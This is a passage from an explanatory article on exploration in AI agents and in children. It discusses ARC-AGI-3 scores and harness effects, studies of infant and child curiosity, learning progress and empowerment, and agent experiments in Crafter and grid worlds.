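The March figure comes from a revision of the benchmark paper, and the first reports gave a best score of 0.37%. The dated figures come from a 22 November copy of ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, so the list's recent entries should be compared with the 99.9% in the table, not the 62.7%.

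A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a model using the Standard harness carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

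Much of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is probably due to memory. As in the maze with pits, an agent that forgets what it has learned has to explore the same things again.

On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter harness used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. This comparison is easier than the one in the scoring formula, but it still rules out exhaustive search as the explanation. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploratory actions than people, even when they won.

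Skill at static puzzles doesn't guarantee this ability. On ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, where the examples are all given in advance. Their ARC-AGI-2 scores are within about two points of each other. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55% and Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.44%, though different harnesses may account for some of this gap.

### How much of this is exploration

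A model can do well on a new game because it explores well or because it has seen similar games before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so its training may have included similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them by exploring that game. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

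The scores also don't show that exploration bonuses are unnecessary in training. We can't tell from the published results which rewards the companies used, so a bonus may have helped produce the behaviour that the models now show without one.

Like other advice, hand-written guidance may not help with tasks it wasn't written for. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a special harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder.

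Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, raises a different objection, that simple tricks can beat all 25 public games. Ten need only one blind action, and eight need the same action repeated up to 200 times. But random play scored zero on the same games in his tests, so "beating" a game here may mean less than completing it under the official rules. The objection also doesn't apply to the scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, which come from games that ARC Prize has not published. Liew's agent, built on a very small language model, explores, checks its ideas and then plans. It solved four of the 25 games, while a version without the exploration stage solved none, so deliberate exploration may still help weaker models.

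ARC Prize stresses that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals. They contain no noisy television, so they can't test whether a model would waste time on one. Every game can also be won, so a model never has to decide whether there is anything worth finding.

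## How children explore and what agents can take from it

ARC-AGI-3 scores models against first-time human players, who can work out an unfamiliar game in few moves. Developmental psychologists study how people come to explore so well, and some now describe children's choices with quantities that programmers also use as intrinsic rewards. Their experiments can show which rewards resemble human curiosity, but testing whether a reward also helps an artificial agent requires training an agent on it.

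### Neither too simple nor too surprising

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, measured when seven- and eight-month-old infants lose interest in a display. In the first experiment, 42 infants watched cartoon boxes that rose and fell, sometimes showing a toy behind them. Each box had its own probability of showing the toy, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and the display normally ran until the infant looked away for a full second.

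The researchers calculated the surprise of each event with a model that starts by treating a toy and an empty box as equally likely, then updates their probabilities by counting how often each occurs. If the toy has appeared four times out of four, the model gives it a probability of 5/6 of appearing again. Another appearance would then have a surprise of 0.26 bits, and an empty box would have a surprise of 2.58 bits. Infants were most likely to look away when the surprise was very low or very high. They were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits, the surprise of an event with a probability of 42%.

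The effect was small in this experiment. Infants were about 5% more likely to look away from an event whose surprise was one standard deviation above or below average than from an event of average surprise. In a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes, the figure was 43% when the model also included which toy had appeared just before. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites similar preferences for medium complexity in children and adults, and gives the common explanation that such material is the most learnable.

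However, Kidd and colleagues measured looking rather than learning. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit of surprise, close to the level the infants preferred, so an agent rewarded for medium surprise could still get stuck watching a noisy television. To avoid this, it would have to track whether its predictions were improving.

### Choosing what to practise

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested whether people notice this. They analysed the choices of 382 adults in an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn a player picked a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, the members differed in one feature, which determined the answer. In the next, a second feature varied but made no difference. In the third, the answer depended on two features together,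 and in the fourth it was random.

After 15 compulsory guesses for each family, players made 250 free choices. The researchers asked about half of the players to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end. They gave the others no goal. The players divided their free choices as follows:

| Family | Players expecting a test | Players with no goal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
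| Two features, one irrelevant | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features, both relevant | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The random family works like a noisy television, and the players who were trying to learn spent the most time on it. They may have taken their poor results as a sign that they needed more practice. They still learned more overall. Of the 196 players expecting a test, 88 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 with no goal. (The percentages printed in the paper for this comparison belong to players who mastered exactly two families, with the groups swapped.)

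To explain individual choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a value:

value = w₁ × recent success + w₂ × learning progress

Recent success is the share of correct answers in the player's last 15 guesses for that family. Learning progress is the difference in success rate between the earlier and later parts of those guesses, so a player who goes from 50% to 80% has a learning progress of 0.3. The researchers fitted the two weights to each player. For more than 70% of players in each group, this model explained their choices better than success alone, progress alone or random choice.

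Among players who mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with about 35% of those who mainly sought out families where they did badly. The researchers sorted players into these groups after the fact, so the comparison can't prove that following progress caused the better results. A causal link is plausible, though, because the players who followed progress were less drawn to the random family.

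Young children seem to choose in a similar way. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 Dutch four-year-olds played a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding and could switch to another character whenever they liked. They favoured characters that were new to them and characters on which they were making more progress, and the children most interested in progress also learned better. An earlier study, *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found that people stay longer where they are making more progress and that both expected progress and novelty affect where they go next.

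These results don't settle how an agent should calculate progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for using the size of the change in performance and ignoring its direction. The choice matters when performance falls, for example because the rules have changed. An agent that rewards only improvement would then leave the task just when it had something to relearn. But ignoring direction makes noise look like progress. When a player guesses at random 15 times, performance in the two parts of the run typically differs by about 0.2, although the signed differences average out to zero over many runs. Chartouny and colleagues call for new experiments to distinguish between the possible interpretations.

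Exploration also narrows with age. Giron and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, compare this change to the cooling of a search algorithm. In simulated annealing, the best-known algorithm of this kind, a "temperature" controls how readily the search accepts a worse option. The search accepts an option that is worse by 1 with a probability of 61% at a temperature of 2, but less than 1% at a temperature of 0.2. As the temperature falls, the search moves from exploring widely to refining what it has found. Programmers already cool their agents in this sense when they reduce the share of random actions during training. This practice resembles children's development, but programmers can't infer from the resemblance how fast to cool a particular agent.

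### Learning causes by gaining control

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argued in 2024 that learning about causes and gaining empowerment support each other. She and her co-authors develop the argument in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025). They start from the view that X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. A barometer doesn't cause the weather it predicts, because changing its reading wouldn't change the weather.

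One way to learn causes is to compare possible causal diagrams with the evidence. This describes children's conclusions well, but there are too many diagrams to check. There are 25 possible diagrams without loops for three variables, 29,281 for five, and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this search, but it learns only which of the agent's own actions lead to reward.

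Yiu and colleagues propose empowerment as a bridge between the two approaches. A child who seeks empowerment tries varied actions and looks for outcomes that vary with them, whether or not the outcomes are rewarding. She might discover that moving a stick moves whatever it touches, and later use the stick to fetch a toy she can't reach. She could collect individual causal links this way and combine them into larger models without considering every possible causal diagram.

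They support this with earlier studies of infants. In the 1970s, the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to kick. In similar experiments, babies kept making the mobile move after they had mostly stopped watching it, glancing only quickly to check that it had worked. They smiled and cooed when their movements controlled the mobile, but not when it moved independently of them.

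In a 2023 version of the mobile experiment, infants alternated between kicking and lying still. A baby who only wanted to see movement would kick all the time. Neither the kicking nor the mobile's movement would then vary, so the mutual information between them would be zero. If the baby kicks half the time and the mobile moves whenever she kicks and only then, the mutual information is 1 bit. The pauses therefore fit a desire for control better than a desire for movement, although a baby may also pause because she is tired.

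Older children can also learn from other people's actions. If two-year-olds see a hand push a toy car into a block and a light come on, they will push the car into the block themselves. If they see the car move on its own, they look towards the light expecting it to come on, but they don't try to make it happen. Children don't make such inferences from events that nobody caused until they are about four.

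Yiu and colleagues write that an accurate causal model "necessarily" increases empowerment and that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate model. Both claims are too strong under the original definition of empowerment. A child who learns how a remote control works gains effective empowerment, because she can now use its buttons, but her potential empowerment stays the same, because what the buttons can do hasn't changed. Some causal knowledge gives no control. Knowing that the moon causes the tides, for example, doesn't let anyone control either. Viteri and colleagues' example of the alarm and the display shows that an agent can also maximise empowerment without improving its model, by endlessly using controls it already understands.

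Yiu and colleagues say existing mathematics doesn't fully capture the link between causal learning and empowerment. Theories of causal learning usually treat interventions as coming from outside the learner's model, even though experimenters use their models to decide what to try. Reinforcement learning usually treats empowerment as a property of places in the world, but people often gain it by understanding the world better.

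*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) applies a similar argument to machines. An agent that learns only from recorded data may mistake correlation for causation, so the paper uses empowerment to decide what the agent represents. One representation captures which outcomes the agent can influence from a state, and another captures how different policies can reach that state.

### Three star machines

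Yiu and colleagues tested the idea with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. On a screen, a narrator dropped stars into three machines, each with a large, a medium and a small slot:

- The *one-size machine* always produced the same size of star, whichever slot the narrator used.
- The *matching machine* produced a large star from the large slot, a medium one from the medium slot and a small one from the small slot.
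- The *random machine* produced all three sizes, with no connection to the slot.

The matching machine gives its user log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of empowerment, and the other two give none. The researchers call the one-size machine "controllable", but the user's choice of slot makes no difference, so it is only reliable. A reward for surprise would favour the random machine, which produces 1.58 bits of surprise per star.

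Participants then had to make new things. When each machine gained an extra-small slot and the task was to make an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the matching machine, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Participants also applied the pattern to hats and to the brightness of light bulbs. In one version of the bulb task, only one of the 12 slots was right for a bright bulb, and 58% of children and 70% of adults found it.

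These tasks show that children can recognise and use control, but they are weak evidence that children want control for its own sake, because a task such as making a small hat requires a machine that makes small things on demand. The final question was closer to a test of motivation, because it asked which machine participants would keep. For work, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the matching machine. For play, 59% of adults chose it but only 31% of children did, and the children's choices were spread almost evenly over the three machines.

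This fits poorly with the view that empowerment drives children's exploration, because the effect should be strongest in play. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain, or that their answers may be noisier than adults'. A child who had seen only nine stars from the random machine might also reasonably suspect a pattern she hadn't found yet.

In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines. On one, the slot controlled the star's size while its brightness varied at random, and on the other it was the reverse. Asked for an extra-large star, 46% of children and 63% of adults picked the correct slot out of eight. About 70% of children also chose the right machine for making bigger things, and about the same share did so for brighter things. Children can thus pick out the feature they control when another is changing at random. The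 study doesn't show a preference for more empowerment, since both machines offer the same amount.

### Little Alchemy and Crafter

Video games let researchers watch people explore worlds with many more possibilities. In Little Alchemy, players combine items to create new ones, which they can use in further combinations. Brändle and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, found that players tended to favour combinations that opened up more possibilities later. They measured empowerment by how useful an item is for making others, which is closer to counting options than to calculating the capacity of a noisy channel. Players also have to guess what an untried combination will produce, and their knowledge of real materials can help.

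In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) compared people with artificial agents in Crafter, the survival game in which Ji and colleagues later trained agents on empowerment. They recruited 51 children aged 6 to 12 at a museum near San Francisco and 24 adults aged 18 to 25 at the University of California, Berkeley. The game was too hard for the youngest children, so the researchers analysed only those aged eight or over. They also excluded participants who never finished a game or whom onlookers interrupted too much, which left 26 children with an average age of 9.4.

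Participants watched a short video about the controls and then played for up to 20 minutes. Nobody told them what to aim for, and the screen showed no score. The researchers had made the game slightly easier by lengthening the days and removing five advanced actions.

The researchers compared these players with four kinds of agent. The first acted at random. The second, NovelD, received a bonus for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory, which it detected with random network distillation. The third, Active Pre-training, received a bonus for visiting varied states. The fourth received an extrinsic reward for unlocking achievements and staying healthy. For each of the three rewards, the researchers trained 13 agents for a million steps each. A person takes about 6,000 steps in 20 minutes, so each agent had well over a hundred times as much practice.

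The researchers scored exploration in five ways. Several use the game's tree of achievements, in which, for example, a player must collect wood before building a table.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mean achievement | Average share of all achievements unlocked per game |
| Map coverage | Average share of the map visited per game |
| Overall achievement | Share of achievements unlocked at least once in any game |
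| Overall breadth | Achievements unlocked level by level, up to and including the first incomplete level of the tree |
| Overall depth | How far down the tree the most advanced achievement lies |

Adults beat NovelD and Active Pre-training on all five scores, and beat the children on every score except breadth. The agents with the extrinsic reward did about as well as adults on mean achievement, which is close to what they were rewarded for. This shows that a million steps were enough for an agent to learn a good deal about the game, so the intrinsic rewards were at least part of the reason NovelD and Active Pre-training did poorly.

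### What the Crafter measures count

Lidayan and colleagues then asked which information measures went with success. They described each situation by what the player was facing, what the player was carrying and any rise in health, food, water or energy since the last step. They left out steps in which the player only moved. From the remaining records they calculated three numbers for each player:

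- *Entropy* is the visitation entropy defined earlier, with these situations as the states.
- *Information gain* gives each pair of situation and action a total of log(1 + N) after N tries. The researchers divided the rise in these totals during a game by the number of steps, and averaged the result over games.
- *Empowerment* is the one-step channel capacity of each situation, which they estimated from the outcomes that the player had seen, using the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. They added this up over all situations.

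Among both children and adults, players with higher entropy and empowerment had higher achievement scores. Information gain was not consistently related to achievement. Over time, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent might do best to seek varied states early and control later.

The correlations don't establish this. When a player makes a pickaxe, every object she faces while carrying it counts as a new situation. Success therefore raises both entropy and the number of situations over which the researchers add up empowerment. Players with no interest in entropy or empowerment would show the same correlations if they did well for other reasons.

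The different shapes of the two curves could also come from the formulas. Suppose a player spends equal time in every situation she has found, and each has an empowerment of 1 bit:

| Situations found | Entropy | Total empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 10 bits |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 1,000 bits |

If a player discovers new situations at a constant rate, her entropy will flatten while her total empowerment rises in a straight line. This matches the data, even though the player never changes what she is looking for. Average empowerment per situation would better test whether players moved towards places where they had more control.

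Another weakness of the estimate is that Lidayan and colleagues assume an untried action is equally likely to lead to any situation. Taken literally, this means that pressing one useless button in a new situation can make the player appear to have control. If there are 100 possible situations, the calculation gives 0.96 bits, because the button's "known" result is easy to distinguish from the scattered results assumed for the other buttons. This false control disappears only when the player has tried the other buttons too.

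The researchers measured information gain with a count of tries instead of a change in beliefs, so their result is weak evidence about information gain as defined earlier. In bits, the first try of an action in a given situation adds 1 and the tenth adds 0.14, whether or not the action does anything. The researchers note that a player can score highly by trying many useless actions. The other two measures are totals over a player's whole experience, but this one is an average per step, so repeated actions lower it. A player who learned a great deal and then used that knowledge could get a low score.

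The researchers acknowledge that choosing how to describe a situation also involves judgement. Active Pre-training's reward was meant to increase entropy, but the agent had lower entropy than the other trained agents. It was maximising variety in its own learned description of the game, which evidently differed from the researchers' description. An agent with an "entropy" reward may therefore not pursue the kind of variety associated with human success.

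People also brought knowledge that the agents lacked. Crafter is modelled on Minecraft, which 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played. Even a newcomer to both games knows that trees provide wood and that skeletons are dangerous. This knowledge could explain much of the gap between people and agents, and a different reward would not supply it. The study also included no agent trained on empowerment. Ji and colleagues' later agents did well in Crafter with an empowerment reward, but they played a different version of the game and were not compared with human players.

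### Talking through a game

Lidayan and colleagues also recorded what players said to themselves. The children spoke about 16 words a minute, twice as many as the adults. The researchers used a language model to sort the remarks into goals, such as wanting to get a tree, and questions, such as asking where to find stone. Goals made up 21% of the children's remarks and 10% of the adults'.

The more often children named goals, the more achievements they unlocked per game, with a correlation of 0.8. Asking questions showed no such correlation, and neither kind of remark was correlated with success in adults. The result for children fits with the finding that agents can explore better when a language model suggests goals. But only ten children spoke enough for the analysis, which the researchers describe as exploratory. The correlation may also arise because children who are already doing well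 have more goals to talk about.

### Combining curiosity with control

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tried combining the two motives in artificial agents. Their first agent kept a table of what each action did in a grid with walls, deadly lava and slippery ice. The agent started in a corner, behind a narrow exit. They ran it for 10,000 steps with each of several rewards and repeated this five times.

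With information gain as its reward, the agent discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept going onto the ice and sliding into the lava. With one-step empowerment, it stayed at the start and never died. It could turn left, turn right or go forward, so any ordinary cell gave it three distinct outcomes, or 1.58 bits of empowerment, and it had nothing to gain by leaving. When the researchers added the two rewards together, the agent explored most of the grid and learned to avoid the ice, so it made more discoveries per death than with either reward alone.

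The second agent used Dreamer, a system that learns a compressed description of the world from images. Combining the rewards gave this agent a smaller advantage. Mantiuk and colleagues also trained Dreamer agents without a task in four types of grid, then gave them a task in new grids of the same type. Novelty and information gain prepared them better for predictable grids, while empowerment prepared them better for grids with random changes. The combined rewards generally worked at least as well as the separate ones.

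The Dreamer results are weaker evidence about information gain than they seem. The reward compares what the model predicted before an observation with what it infers afterwards. For a fair coin, the reward is 1 bit on every toss, the same as a reward for surprise. Agents with this reward spent their time watching walls that moved at random, as one would expect of agents that seek surprise.

Neither this study nor the Crafter comparison shows that switching from novelty to control during training helps. Lidayan and colleagues inferred the idea from how players' scores changed over time and didn't train an agent that switched. Mantiuk and colleagues combined the two rewards by a fixed rule and left varying the balance to future work. Their sum may already produce a gradual shift toward control, because information gain shrinks as a tabular agent learns its world, while empowerment does not.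 A proper test would compare a planned switch with a fixed mixture and with a switch in the opposite direction, using the same agent and amount of training.

### Deciding what to represent

Gopnik's argument is about gaining better understanding as well as reaching positions from which an agent can do more. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) therefore applies empowerment to the agent's own knowledge. In a world like Minecraft, an agent seeking ordinary empowerment might build a fortress suited to the local forest. An agent seeking *representational empowerment* would learn about materials and building techniques that it could use anywhere.

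*What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the capacity of a channel from changes in the agent's model to the models that result. In practice, it counts two models as different only if they let the agent achieve different goals. Suppose one change lets the agent open a door, another lets it cross a river, and ten others make no difference to what it can do. Those ten count as a single result, so there are three distinguishable results and the measure is about 1.58 bits. However, the measure counts losses of ability as well as gains, so a change that made the agent forget how to open the door could count as much as one that taught it how.

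Dai and colleagues compared this measure with the choices of 70 adults in an alchemy game. Participants changed the temperature, colour or weight of one flask to see how this affected the other flasks. Before each test they chose whether to measure the results on a scale of two, four or eight levels. Finer scales showed more detail but were noisier. In each of four tasks, participants ran up to 20 tests and then tried to achieve two goals, such as bringing a particular flask to a given weight.

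Participants used the medium scale for 43% of their tests, the fine scale for 38% and the coarse scale for 19%. Those who relied more on the medium scale achieved slightly more goals (a correlation of 0.24). In the main analysis, representational empowerment predicted the choice of scale better than information gain or ordinary empowerment did, but the human evidence for the measure is weak. The result depends on assumptions about how participants updated their beliefs, and across 12 versions of these assumptions the typical improvement in prediction was close to zero. Much of the behaviour was also habit, since participants repeated their previous choice of scale 67% of the time.

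Simulations gave clearer results. Dai and colleagues generated 30 random causal networks and let agents run 1,000 tests per task, with one rule for choosing the scale and another for choosing what to test. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the agent finds most of the true causal links and reports few false ones. On tasks held back from training, the scores were as follows:

| Rule for the scale | Rule for what to test | Score |
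|---|---|---|
| Representational empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.703 |
| Representational empowerment | Random | 0.507 |
| Information gain | Ordinary empowerment | 0.425 |
| Random | Ordinary empowerment | 0.376 |
| Ordinary empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.120 |

Ordinary empowerment was useful for deciding what to test but bad for choosing the scale. It always favoured the finest scale, because eight levels look like more possible outcomes than four, even when noise makes the eight hard to tell apart.

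These results come from a setting where the medium scale was most reliable. When the coarse scale was most reliable, the agent using representational empowerment still chose the fine scale 91% of the time, and its score fell to 0.139. The paper's main text explains this choice by saying that an agent with 1,000 tests can average out the noise. But the low score shows that the choice didn't help the agent find the causal links, and the appendix calls it a negative result.

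In the last experiment, a language model proposed symbols and rules for planning in two kinds of grid game, and a program decided which to keep for later tasks. The program could not calculate representational empowerment here, so it estimated how much each proposal raised success on a set of trial goals and subtracted a penalty for storing it. It kept general rules, such as getting a key before going on, and dropped rules about picking up an object at one particular position. On new tasks, the system succeeded 47% of the time in one game and 48% in the other, compared with 3% and 6% for a version that kept every reliable proposal.

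Both versions generated proposals the same way, so the difference is good evidence that an agent benefits from being selective, though it comes from only three training runs per game. It is weaker evidence for empowerment in particular, because the program's score counts useful gains and does not include mutual information. The method also depends on the trial goals. One new task required placing objects next to each other, but the language model had only suggested goals about single objects or the agent itself. Those goals could not show that a rule for "next to" was useful, and every method succeeded at the task less than 15% of the time.
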